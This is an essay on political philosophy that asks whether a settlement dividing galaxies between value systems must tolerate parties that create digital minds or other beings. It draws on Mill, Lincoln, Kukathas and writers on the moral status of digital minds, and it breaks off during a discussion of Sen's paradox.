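# Creating new beings as a limit on toleration between value systems

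## Dividing resources between value systems

In a live-and-let-live settlement, groups that disagree about what is worth bringing about divide the available resources. Each group rules its own share and does not interfere with what the others do with theirs. Some of the treaties that ended Europe's religious wars were roughly like this. Recent writers have proposed much larger settlements because they think people may one day be able to use the resources of other stars and galaxies, and will probably disagree about what to do with them.

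Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill sketch such a division in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run future. In their example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views. They would be content with what MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a common-sense utopia, a society like the present one but free of its most glaring flaws and rich in the things people already want. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who hold the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so that adding happy lives improves it. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other galaxy within reach, each has a future very close to the best it could have had by its own standards.

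The two groups can divide the universe because they want different things from it. People who want good ordinary lives near home soon run out of uses for extra galaxies, while total utilitarians can always use more but don't mind which ones they get. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a similar split and note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 for keeping the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth. They cite estimates of 100 billion to a trillion stars in the Milky Way, and 100 billion to a trillion galaxies in the universe. Only some of those galaxies are within reach, but total utilitarians would still lose almost nothing by giving up one.

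Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from a bargain between two groups that both want as much of everything as they can get, but for different purposes. Sometimes a hybrid can suit both groups. Hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But two groups that value worship and disagree about which deity to worship have no such hybrid, and may find it harder to strike a deal with each other than with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

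*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an online essay, proposes many borders instead of one, dividing space into shells around the Earth. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or going to parties at the weekend, get the inner shells, and "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, get the distant galaxies. Mundane values can be satisfied with human-scale quantities of resources, whereas exotic values always benefit from more. One per cent of the cosmos could therefore satisfy mundane values to about 99 per cent, and the rest could do the same for exotic values.

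The essay numbers its shells from 0 to 9. Level 0 is the present world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty, and people there still drive cars and go to work. At Level 3, material scarcity has ended. At Level 6, everything runs on a computer simulation, but the minds inside it still have a recognisably human psychology. Level 7 has minds that are not human in any meaningful sense. Level 8 has moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake) in states of "optimized welfare". They might be vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria, or one enormous mind, and there may be no one at that level who can act morally. Level 9 may have no moral patients at all.

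*Stratified Utopia* puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5 per cent. The case for taking it seriously is that markets, negotiations and even wars could all lead to it, because in each of them a resource tends to go to whoever wants it most. An appendix describes the same structure with bad outcomes in place of good ones, including shells of simulated hells. The arrangement needs firewalls to keep information from flowing inward from the outer shells, so people at Level 0 might know very little about what goes on at Level 8.

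A group's value system is its settled view of what is worth bringing about, and its allotment is the share of resources that a settlement places under the group's control. The groups that make the settlement are its parties.

### Toleration

Parties to a settlement like this will often dislike what their neighbours do. A total utilitarian may see a great deal of waste in the Milky Way, and someone with common-sense values may find Level 8 revolting. To keep the peace, they have to practise toleration, which means refraining, for a reason, from stopping something they object to and could stop.

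That definition includes an objection because a party without one is merely indifferent or approving, and a reason because a party may otherwise hold back out of laziness or distraction. Philosophers disagree about the part concerning power. Andrew Jason Cohen, in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders* (2007), requires that the tolerant agent believe she has the power to interfere. Rainer Forst, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, holds that a weak minority can also be tolerant if it would not suppress others even if it could. Both views exclude someone who puts up with something only because she is powerless to stop it.

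On Cohen's definition, a party that believes it can never reach or influence a distant galaxy does not tolerate what happens there. It could choose whether to tolerate those things only earlier, while the parties were still negotiating the terms.

Forst distinguishes several conceptions of toleration, of which the coexistence conception is the closest to a division of galaxies. In this conception, groups of roughly equal power compromise because they see that mutual toleration serves their interests better than conflict. His example is the Augsburg Peace Treaty of 1555, between Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire. Such a compromise may last only as long as the balance of power, because a group that becomes stronger than the others may no longer see any reason for restraint.

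Toleration also needs limits, as philosophers who defend it generally say. Forst describes three regions of practices: those one agrees with, those one thinks wrong but can tolerate, and those one cannot tolerate at all. A practice falls in the third region when the reasons for rejecting it outweigh the reasons for accepting it. If nothing could outweigh the reasons for accepting a practice, a tolerant person would have to stand by during a murder. In Cohen's example, Laura publishes attacks on the state and Sam goes on a murderous rampage. The state must put up with Laura and stop Sam, even though he may be acting just as freely as she is.

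The concept of toleration cannot determine its own limit. Forst calls it "normatively dependent", meaning that the grounds for objecting, accepting and rejecting must all come from elsewhere. A slogan like "no toleration of the intolerant" does not set the limit either, because people have often used it to call whichever group they already disliked intolerant. A settlement therefore needs an independent account of what its parties may not do, even within their own domains.

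### The harm principle

John Stuart Mill gave the most influential such account in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that coercing someone can be justified only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. Others may argue with that person, plead with him or avoid his company, but they may not force him to live better.

The principle rests on a distinction between conduct that concerns oneself and conduct that concerns others. Mill protects whatever affects only the agent, "directly, and in the first instance", and whatever affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Adults may also combine for any purpose that does not harm outsiders, provided nobody has forced or deceived them into joining. Mill restricts the doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties", because children need protection from themselves as well as from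 others.

Mill considers the objection that no one lives in isolation, so a man who ruins himself also hurts his family and sets a bad example. He grants much of this. Conduct that breaks a definite obligation to someone else, or creates a definite risk of damage, is no longer only a person's own affair. A policeman should therefore be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. But when conduct breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person, Mill thinks society can bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

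Mill never precisely defines "harm". Cohen borrows a definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm must both set back someone's interests and wrong that person. If a sneeze knocks over a very frail man, it sets back his interests, but the sneezer has not wronged him. This definition helps, but people who disagree about what counts as a wrong will also disagree about what counts as a harm.

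Mill imagines a country with a Muslim majority that wants to ban eating pork. The majority is sincerely disgusted by the practice and sincerely believes that God forbids it. Mill replies that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes and self-regarding concerns. This is a persuasive answer to the majority's complaint, but Mill considers only whether people who eat pork harm people who don't, and not whether they harm the pig.

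### Neutrality

The parties will also need some common rules, if only about borders. Liberal neutrality is the view that such rules should not rest on any one contested idea of the good life. Most of the literature on it is about states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives several formulations. The most relevant here is that a state should not justify what it does by appealing to conceptions of the good about which reasonable people disagree.

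A rule with a neutral justification can still have very unequal effects. For example, the justification for a rule against sending probes into another party's allotment is peace, which every party has some reason to want. But the rule may seriously constrain a party whose values call for endless expansion, while hardly affecting people who want to stay near the Earth. It would therefore not be neutral if neutrality required equal effects.

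Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), shows that almost everything a state does would fail a test of neutral effects. Even basic liberties make life harder for some ways of living, since unpopular groups can no longer stop their members from leaving. Few liberals think they owe those groups compensation, so neutrality of effect can hardly be what they mean by neutrality. But Patten thinks that neutrality of justification is too weak a requirement. A government might establish the majority's church to make people more willing to obey the law, without taking any view on whether the religion is true. Its justification would be neutral even though the policy plainly favours one religion. Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good, however successful they turn out to be.

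Patten bases neutrality on the value of a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means people's ability to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. Someone whose conception requires denying others that opportunity therefore cannot demand neutral treatment for it. Perfectionists, who think a state may promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones, go further and reject neutrality as a general constraint.

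### What a settlement takes for granted

A division of the galaxies combines these ideas. It treats what each party does at home as that party's own concern, and it asks for common rules that people with very different values could accept. It also makes some assumptions that are easy to miss, because they hold well enough in simple cases:

1. The parties are known. When they draw up the terms, everyone with a stake in them belongs to some party, and someone can speak for each.
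2. The members consent. Those who live under a party's rule have agreed to it, or at least could refuse.
3. Effects stay within each allotment. What one party does at home does not damage what another party has.

Two neighbours who agree on a fence can leave each other alone without giving up much or wronging anybody, because both are present, both are adults, and neither one's choice of furniture affects the other's house. If one of them starts a fire, the third assumption fails, and the other may complain. It can also fail when nothing physical crosses the fence, as when one neighbour demands payment for not doing something at home that the other abhors.

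A party might use its share of resources to create new beings. A created being is a moral patient, biological or digital, that exists because a party chose to make it. Children are the most familiar example. Any community that lasts will have them, and Mill counted causing a human being to exist among the most responsible things a person can do. People also breed animals in enormous numbers, and by Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure they slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. A party with better tools could engineer new kinds of animals with different bodies and desires.

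Recent authors discuss digital minds, which would run on computers, more than any other case. Whether any such mind could be a moral patient is an open question. If one could, people could create far more moral patients this way than by having children or breeding animals. A child needs parents and years of care, and an animal needs food and somewhere to live, while a digital mind needs hardware and energy and can be copied by its maker. A single mind for each star in the Milky Way would outnumber all living humans by more than ten to one, and nothing suggests that a star could support only one.

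Parties might create new beings for many reasons. Total utilitarians would do it to increase total welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might simply want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, and others who might create digital servants because it suited them, even though the servants' lives could have little value or even be bad.

It is hard even to describe what goes wrong in the worst of these cases. The being might never have existed if its maker had chosen differently, so it is hard to say whom the choice harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. But the beings would still exist within someone's allotment, and they could fare well or badly. It is unclear whether an agreement to leave one another alone still holds when one party uses its share to create beings who never agreed to anything and whom it can help or wrong.

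## The argument that created beings are third parties

The parties to a settlement can give up their own claims against each other, but they cannot give up anyone else's. A third party is someone whom an arrangement affects but who is neither a party to it nor a consenting member of one. If created beings are third parties, a promise between their makers and the neighbours does not settle how the makers may treat them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

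1. What a party does in its allotment is its own business only so far as it affects the people who chose it, or others who have consented.
2. A created being is not a part of its maker. It has interests of its own, and its maker's conduct affects them.
3. A created being has not consented to its maker's rule.
4. The fact that a party made a being does not entitle that party to treat it worse than a stranger.
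5. So the way a party treats the beings it creates is not its private business, and outsiders have the same kind of reason to object as they would if it treated a stranger that way.

Suppose a traveller's ship breaks down in a distant galaxy, and the party ruling there imprisons and tortures him. The other parties may be too far away to help, and they may have promised never to cross the border. But they would not regard his torture as a local custom, like driving on the left. If the argument is sound, they should take the same view when the party created its victim instead of capturing him.

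The argument assumes that the being is a moral patient, which some parties may dispute. The conclusion also does not imply that anyone may invade, since outsiders who have a reason to object may have stronger reasons not to intervene. Even Mill's harm principle does not make every harm to others a good enough reason for coercion. For example, someone who wins a place in a competitive examination harms the candidates who lose, and society rightly allows this.

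### Waste and cruelty

If every disappointment counted as an effect under premise 1, no party could do anything its neighbours disliked, and there would be nothing to tolerate. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which the neighbours have plenty to dislike but there is no victim. ("Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI that kills everyone and turns the universe into paperclips.) He imagines a liberal society much like the present one, with one group added. Its members are human, kind and scrupulous about the law, and they want to spend their money on making paperclips more than on anything else. They keep boxes of paperclips in their garages, and the rich ones own warehouses of them.

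A neighbour who wants to stop them has a meddling preference, which is a preference about what others do within their own domain. Liberals generally think people should not enforce such preferences, whether the domain contains paperclips, stamps or noise music. (Preferences of this kind are also central to a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about conflicts between liberty and unanimous choice.)

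Carlsmith then imagines that the group becomes far more powerful and comes to own most of the resources of the future through honest work and fair trade. Everyone else still has plenty of room, and no suffering or slavery is hidden among the paperclips. He thinks turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to being invaded. The paperclip lovers have wronged nobody, even if someone else could have used the galaxies much better.

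Carlsmith reaches a different verdict about digital minds. People may one day be able to create suffering on a personal computer, and he thinks owning the computer and the backyard it stands in would no more entitle them to abuse a digital mind than to abuse a child. He points out that when liberals approve of crossing a boundary, it is often because someone is violating another boundary inside it. A parent's home is protected, but so is the child's body, so an official who enters the home to stop a beating is enforcing the same kind of rule that normally keeps her out.

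The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to persuade the podcaster Lex Fridman that he too would take over an alien civilisation if he were trapped inside it. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's aliens had wars and something like factory farming, and changes the example so that the aliens are peaceful, feel no suffering and very little happiness, and use everything they have to make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave these aliens alone, perhaps escaping to another planet, even though he would much rather they were having fun.

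A total utilitarian could reply that failing to create happiness is as great a loss as destroying it, so a galaxy of paperclips may be worse than a small prison. That may be a reasonable way to rank outcomes. But a total utilitarian who accepts a live-and-let-live settlement has already agreed to tolerate waste in other people's galaxies, and has made no such agreement on behalf of the prisoners. Carlsmith expects that drawing the line between paperclip lovers and torturers will require some specifically human values, and he does not think liberalism is neutral here.

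### Governing someone else

The classic form of premise 1 is Mill's rule that adults may combine for any purpose that does not harm outsiders. He adds that an agreement that violates the rights of third parties does not bind anyone. He also notes that an agreement can create third parties. A marriage may have "called third parties into existence", and the husband and wife then have obligations to their children that they cannot cancel by agreeing to part.

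Mill complained that his contemporaries resented legal interference in how a father treated his children more than almost any interference with his own conduct, as if the children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". He argued that a man should be free in his own concerns, but not in acting for another person "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". Mill thought the state should closely watch any power it lets one person hold over another. He wanted it to test every child's reading from an early age and to fine fathers who, without a good excuse, had left their children untaught.

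A party's ownership of its computers gives the digital minds running on them no say in how they are treated. This is easy to overlook because people use the word "own" for such different things. A party has its own galaxy, computers and citizens, and its own digital minds seem to belong on the same list.

Abraham Lincoln, in his *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise*, given at Peoria, Illinois, in October 1854, makes the same objection to a whole community. The Kansas-Nebraska Act had just let settlers in two territories decide whether to allow slavery. Senator Stephen Douglas, who wrote the act, defended it as self-government. Lincoln said he believed in self-government too. He thought people and communities should do as they please with what is exclusively their own, partly because this saves everyone from quarrels about matters that don't concern them. He did not want to trouble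 himself with "the oyster laws of Virginia, or the cranberry laws of Indiana".

Lincoln said that whether slavery was a matter of this kind depended on whether the enslaved person was a man. If he was, a white man who governed him as well as himself was practising despotism, because "no man is good enough to govern another man, without that other's consent". Douglas had mocked his opponents for thinking that the people of Nebraska could govern themselves but not "a few miserable" slaves. Lincoln accepted that Nebraskans were as good as anyone else, but argued that nobody's virtue could replace the consent of the people he ruled.

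Some of Douglas's supporters said that the people of Nebraska should decide whether to allow slavery there because they had the most at stake. Lincoln replied that if the other states may not decide for Nebraska, then by the same rule thirty-one Nebraskans may not decide for the thirty-second, and each settler must choose for himself whether to keep slaves. One can take this reply further, since the slave has the most at stake. The same objection applies to a party that claims authority over the beings it creates because it has more at stake than its neighbours, since those beings have even more at stake.

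Lincoln did not think the defenders of slavery sincerely believed that slaves were mere property. He asked why Southerners had joined the North in 1820 in making the African slave trade a capital crime if taking a slave to Nebraska was no more wrong than taking a hog there. Nobody, he pointed out, had ever proposed to hang a man for catching wild horses. He also noted that the country had 433,643 free black people, who would have been worth over $200 million at slave prices, and he thought only a sense of justice could have led owners to give up so much money.

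In the same speech, however, Lincoln denied that he wanted political and social equality, said he would not know what to do about slavery where it already existed, and was willing to support laws for returning fugitives. He opposed only the spread of slavery, so he could believe that the slaves were being wronged and still accept a compromise that left millions of them enslaved.

### Nobody consents to being created

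Premise 3 is hardly controversial, because nobody can ask a being for permission before it exists, and a newborn cannot give permission afterwards. But this is true of every child, and most people do not think it is wrong to have children. If it were always wrong to create someone without consent, the argument would rule out having children in happy families as well as creating beings in cruel laboratories.

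Lack of consent has the more limited role here of removing a defence. When an adult joins a strict monastery, outsiders who think the life miserable have reason to doubt their own judgement. As Mill says, a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. A being that the monks built in the monastery has given no such evidence. The monks may still be treating it well, but they will have to show this by how its life goes, since it never chose to join.

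The law on children works in much this way. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness with custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. One evening Prince let Betty offer religious magazines in the street, about twenty feet from her. Massachusetts barred girls under eighteen from selling goods in public places, and its courts fined Prince. She argued that this violated her religious freedom and her authority as a guardian, and the defence had tried to show that Betty herself thought preaching was her religious duty.

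The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It conceded that a similar ban on adults would be unconstitutional, but held that "neither rights of religion nor rights of parenthood are beyond limitation". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Prince v. Massachusetts* relates that the majority thought adults may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. Betty's apparent willingness made no difference. The Court relied partly on society's interest in children growing up to be good citizens, which people in one galaxy may not have in the children of another. But it also mentioned "the interest of youth itself", which does not depend on where the child lives.

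A created being could consent later, once it could understand the question. That consent would count for something, though less if its maker had designed the being to say yes. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, even for an AI as capable as a human adult.

Some philosophers have thought that the maker owes the created being something because she did not consent to being created. *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) tries to explain why Immanuel Kant thought parents had a duty to make their children happy. On its account, the duty is a way of compensating a child for bringing her into existence on the parents' own initiative, and so giving her a need for happiness. The article also argues that Kant's remarks could support a case against having children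 at all, though his wider views keep him from drawing that conclusion. Premise 3 does not commit anyone to that conclusion either, since one can think that parents owe their child something because she never asked to be born, yet not think they were wrong to have her.

### "I made it"

A maker may grant that its creation is a separate being with interests and still think that having made it changes what others can complain about. This view has at least three possible defenses: created beings matter less, they belong to their makers, or they owe their makers so much that they have no right to complain.

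*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) proposes two principles that conflict with the idea that created beings matter less. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status, so two beings that function alike and have the same experiences matter equally, even if one grew in a womb and the other came from a factory. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in their physical material. A digital mind that thought and felt exactly as a human does would therefore have the moral status of a human, even if a company had recently built it.

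These principles have limits. Bostrom and Shulman mention theories on which a being's relationships can raise its status, as may happen with pets and human babies. They also mention Shelly Kagan's view that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human could so easily have had typical human abilities. On such theories, a created being might rank below another with the same mind. But while these theories explain how a being can gain status beyond what its own capacities would give it, they don't explain how it could lose status because somebody made it.

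Equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect, either. A state might reasonably limit the votes of people who had copied themselves a million times to win an election. Most created beings would not be duplicates of any human, so the principles cannot directly determine how much each of them matters, and rule out only one reason for giving them less weight.

The idea that makers own what they make has been a problem for libertarians, who generally think that people own themselves and whatever they produce by working on unowned materials. *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory* (Andersson 2007) examines Susan Moller Okin's objection to Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher. Okin pointed out that people are products of someone's labour. If producers own their products, mothers own their children, and it is hard to see how anyone comes to own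 herself.

John Locke answered that parents do not make their children in the sense that would give them ownership, because they neither understand nor control the process. Andersson replies that the same is true of farmers and their crops. Locke's answer would also protect digital minds poorly, since an engineer who had designed every detail of a mind would come much closer than any parent to understanding and controlling how it was made. John Simmons has a better answer, which is that labour cannot create property in a being born to govern itself. A kidnapper works hard to capture a victim, and a surgeon works hard to save a patient, but neither comes to own the person.

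Infants cannot govern themselves yet, so Andersson bases their self-ownership on their potential to do so. That would cover a digital mind that was going to mature, but not an engineered animal or one of the small euphoric minds in *Stratified Utopia* that might never make a decision. For beings like these, an opponent of ownership has to make the simpler argument that someone can own a thing without being free to do whatever they like to it, as many people believe about dogs.

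The remaining defence is that the being would not have existed without its maker, and so has nothing to resent if its life has been good overall. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, call this the Objection from Existential Debt and give the example of a robot with human-like intelligence and feelings that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had.

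Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the robot's case with that of a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. His parents then decide they would rather have a boat. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, so he has had years of happiness that he would otherwise have missed. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this obviously does not excuse the parents, and they see no relevant difference between the boy and the robot. They are less sure about a steer that has lived well on a hillside before the rancher kills it for meat.

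Nozick had used a similar case in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A couple who have reached a limit on family size ask to have one more child on the understanding that they will kill it at the age of three, or twenty-three. The child would be better off than if it had never lived. Nozick rejects the proposal because once someone exists, others may not do whatever they like to him, even if his life is still good on the whole. "An existing person has claims", even against people who created him in order to violate them. Nozick thinks animals may have such claims too, though perhaps weaker ones. His rejection of the proposal is notable because few philosophers have defended so strongly the right to do as one likes with one's own property.

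Schwitzgebel and Garza go further and argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers. Unlike a passer-by, a robot's maker brought it into existence and chose its temperament, and so is responsible for supporting it, or at least for sending it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. An employer usually owes an employee less than this. A parent is a closer comparison, though parents have never been able to set their child's normal level of happiness. They think the best comparison may be a god when someone runs a simulated world of conscious beings and can send disasters and raise the dead. Such a person, they argue, would have a god's obligation not to let the inhabitants suffer needlessly.

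These special duties belong to the maker, so they do not by themselves give the neighbours any extra duties, but they do give them another ground for objecting. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a parent has two reasons not to harm her child, the child's moral status and her relationship to it. If a party tortures a stranger, the neighbours can object on the basis of the stranger's moral status, and if the party made the victim, they can add that it had a special duty to look after them.

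### How far the conclusion goes

People who accept that created beings are third parties can still disagree about where toleration should end. On a torment version, it ends when a party creates beings with lives full of severe suffering. On a standard version, it ends when a party treats any created being below a minimum standard that every created being can claim. On a veto version, it ends whenever a party creates beings that the others do not want it to create. To compare these versions, we can imagine that one party rules a remote galaxy, that nothing there affects anything outside it, and that the party puts the galaxy to different uses.

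If a party makes paperclips, all three versions allow this, because the party has created no one. This is awkward for the veto version, under which the other parties would have to tolerate a galaxy full of paperclips but could forbid the same party to fill it with happy people.

On all three versions of the argument, creating tormented minds is wrong. The torment version needs the fewest controversial assumptions, since one can recognise agony without a theory of the good life. It should also require most parties to give up very little. Shulman and Bostrom think that measures against superhumanly bad lives could be part of a consensus policy, because humanity can flourish without any such lives and because they are terrible according to so many moral views. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid suffering minds made for entertainment but would let a contented digital actor play a character in pain,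 so only a party that wanted the pain to be real would lose much.

The torment version is more demanding than it may appear. Suppose a total utilitarian party can make blissful minds using few resources, but one in a million comes out in permanent agony. Total welfare in the galaxy is enormous, and nobody intended any harm. But each mind is a third party in its own right, so the 999,999 happy ones cannot consent on behalf of the one in agony. The neighbours have the same reason to object to its treatment as they would if it were the only mind created.

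The torment version allows a galaxy in which every mind is happy. The veto version forbids it if the neighbours disapprove, but the argument doesn't support that veto. The neighbours could object to torture because of what it did to the victims. If they dislike a galaxy of euphoric minds because they find it undignified, or would rather the stars stayed wild, they are objecting on their own behalf, just as they might object to the paperclips. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for force, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

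A defender of the veto might say that new beings can burden everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Any society with a welfare system would have to limit this, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond, because the babies' needs would fall on its other members. The needs of minds created in the remote galaxy do not fall on others in this way. A more radical opponent might say that creating anyone wrongs them, however happy they are. That objection would at least be on the minds' behalf, but it amounts to a version of the standard view with a standard that no creator can meet, and it would also apply to the opponent's own children.

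The standard version seems closer to what most people believe about children, which is that parents may not do anything they like short of torture. Mill held that people commit a crime against a child if they bring it into the world without the usual prospects of a life worth wanting, and he also wanted the law to ensure its education. Sarah Prince lost her case over an evening of offering magazines. The torment version would allow the party in the remote galaxy to painlessly delete each of its happy minds after eight years to make room for another, even though, if the minds were like human children, the party would be doing what Ana and Vijay did.

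Deciding what the standard should contain is much harder. Schooling, freedom and a full lifespan are plausible requirements for a human child, but they may make little sense for a mind that already knows everything it needs to, or that would never want a future. A party whose values differ greatly from its neighbours' may also suspect that the minimum they propose is only their own idea of a good life. It may ask why it should accept at home a way of living that it entered the settlement to avoid.

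## The case for leaving creators alone

A party with this suspicion can draw on the work of the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas describes a free society as a group of islands with no ruler over the whole. Each island is a community that lives by its own beliefs, which may leave little room for freedom or equality. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that such a society is liberal because people may form new islands and move between them.

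### Conscience without a central judge

Kukathas wrote about religious and cultural minorities, but his reasons carry over to parties with their own galaxies. His main reason is conscience, which he considers the most important human motive even though other motives often override it. He notes that some people would rather die than act against it. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), he also thinks a mistaken conscience still binds the person who has it, so outsiders should not force people to violate their consciences even when their moral beliefs are false. A party that believed God had told it to fill its galaxy with worshippers could appeal to this principle, and so could a total utilitarian who felt guilty about leaving any star empty.

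The reviewer wonders what to do when someone feels bound by conscience to do something evil. Thomas Aquinas thought that a person who follows a mistaken conscience may still do wrong if he could have known better. If so, it isn't obvious that others must always give way to him.

Kukathas also denies that people need to examine their lives in order to live well. His main opponent is the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who thinks people should be free to question and revise their aims, and that a state may step in when a community prevents this. Kukathas replies with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village and may be unable to evaluate his beliefs. But the fisherman is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that he may have an interest in avoiding challenges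 to his view of the world. A party could say the same about simple, contented minds in its galaxy, and ask why its neighbours want those minds to examine their lives.

His other main reason is that he distrusts anyone who would judge the islands from above. Kukathas thinks the limits of toleration follow in practice from the balance of power, not from a principle as philosophers may hope, because "might always comes clothed in the philosophy of right". In a lecture printed in Papers on Parliament (1999), he recalls what happened to the Huguenots, the Protestants of France. The Edict of Nantes gave them legal protection in 1598 and promised it would last forever. Later the Crown lodged soldiers in their houses until they converted. In 1685 it revoked the edict on the ground that France had no Protestants left to protect, and it forbade the Huguenots to leave.

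A ban on torture that everybody wanted would create a court that could decide which minds the parties may create and how they must treat them. That court would have power over every galaxy in the settlement, so each party would have good reason to try to capture it, if only to keep the others from doing so. A total utilitarian majority might rule that it is cruel to let anyone age, and a religious majority might rule that it is cruel to bring up anyone without God.

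Critics reply that an archipelago without a judge could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes. He answers that states have a long record of intervening badly. In the discussion after his lecture he mentioned the "stolen generations", the Aboriginal children whom Australian governments took from their families to assimilate them. He added that in the 1930s many Aboriginal people complained of the opposite, that the government would not let them join the rest of society. He thought policy had swung from one extreme to the other. The example matters for created beings because the officials who took the children also claimed to act for young people who could not speak for themselves.

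Scale also matters, because a tyrant on one island harms only the people there, but no one can flee a tyrant who rules the whole archipelago. Jacob Levy (2016), in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, sees this as an old division between liberals who most fear the central state and those who most fear local and traditional authorities. In a reply to Kukathas in the online forum Liberty Matters (2016), Levy doubts that any arrangement can protect people from both a local despot and a distant bureaucracy. Norton thinks the record of failed interventions is a reason for caution, but doesn't show that intervention is never right. He would let the state remove a child whose parents refused it basic medical care.

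Kukathas admits that children are the hardest case for his view. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) quotes his admission that a society like this could contain female genital mutilation and ritual scarring, and that it leaves children "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he thinks giving a state the authority to decide what is morally right for everyone would be worse.

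This is a large concession, because his theory bases a community's authority on people's freedom to associate and to leave. Apart from that freedom, the only limits he places on the community are bans on slavery and physical coercion. He doesn't require members to have chosen to join. One of his examples is Fatima, a wife and mother who accepts her role in her village and has no wish to live elsewhere. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving and she has not rejected her life, even if she doesn't know that leaving is possible.

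By this standard, a contented digital mind could be as free as Fatima, even if its maker had designed it and it had never heard of anywhere else. A mind in constant agony has rejected its life, if it can reject anything. The bans on slavery and coercion should protect it if it counts as a member of the community, but if it counts as a child, Kukathas seems to leave it at its maker's mercy. He therefore defends makers whose creations live strange or narrow lives much better than he defends makers who torture theirs.

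### Mill and the Mormons

The Mormons are the group in Mill's *On Liberty* most like a party with its own galaxy. After a mob killed their founder and others drove them from their first settlements, they moved to a desert far from everyone else. Many people in Britain still said it would be right, though inconvenient, to send an expedition to make them give up polygamy, and one writer called for a "civilizade" instead of a crusade.

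Mill detested Mormon polygamy. He thought it violated the principle of liberty, because it bound the women and freed the men from any equal obligation to them. But he noted that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs. They had grown up learning that they needed a husband, and many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife. The Mormons had not asked other countries to recognise their marriages. They had also moved far away to live by their own laws, and Mill thought they had conceded more than anyone could fairly demand.

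He concluded that only a tyrant's principles could justify stopping them, provided they did not attack other nations and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied with their ways. He did not think one community had a right to force another to be civilised, though those who objected could send missionaries. As long as the sufferers did not ask for help, he saw no reason for people thousands of miles away to end an arrangement that seemed to satisfy everyone directly involved.

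Mill had a more general reason for restraint. He warned against "the logic of persecutors", who think that being right entitles them to persecute others, but that nobody who disagrees may persecute them. If total utilitarians may invade a galaxy because its beings are less happy than they could be, that galaxy's rulers, once strong enough, may invade the utilitarians' galaxy because its beings are undignified.

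All this applies well to adults who move to a remote galaxy and live there in ways that others find appalling, but less well to anyone they create. A digital mind running on its maker's computers cannot leave or send a message asking for help unless its maker lets it. In *Stratified Utopia*, the firewalls that protect the inner shells would block the message even if the maker allowed it.

The silence of the women in Utah was weak evidence that they were content, as Mill partly concedes when he says the world had taught women to think marriage the one thing they needed. A mind inside a sealed computer cannot complain to anyone outside, so its silence is no evidence that it is content. A party that wants the protection Mill offered the Mormons would first have to give its creations some way to complain and to leave.

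### Sen's paradox

The British writers who wanted an expedition to Utah had strong preferences about other people's marriages. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that such preferences cause problems for liberals even when nobody uses force to impose them. He begins with trivial cases, saying that you should be free to choose the colour of your walls even if most people would like them white, and to sleep on your belly even if most people are "nosey" enough to want you on your back.

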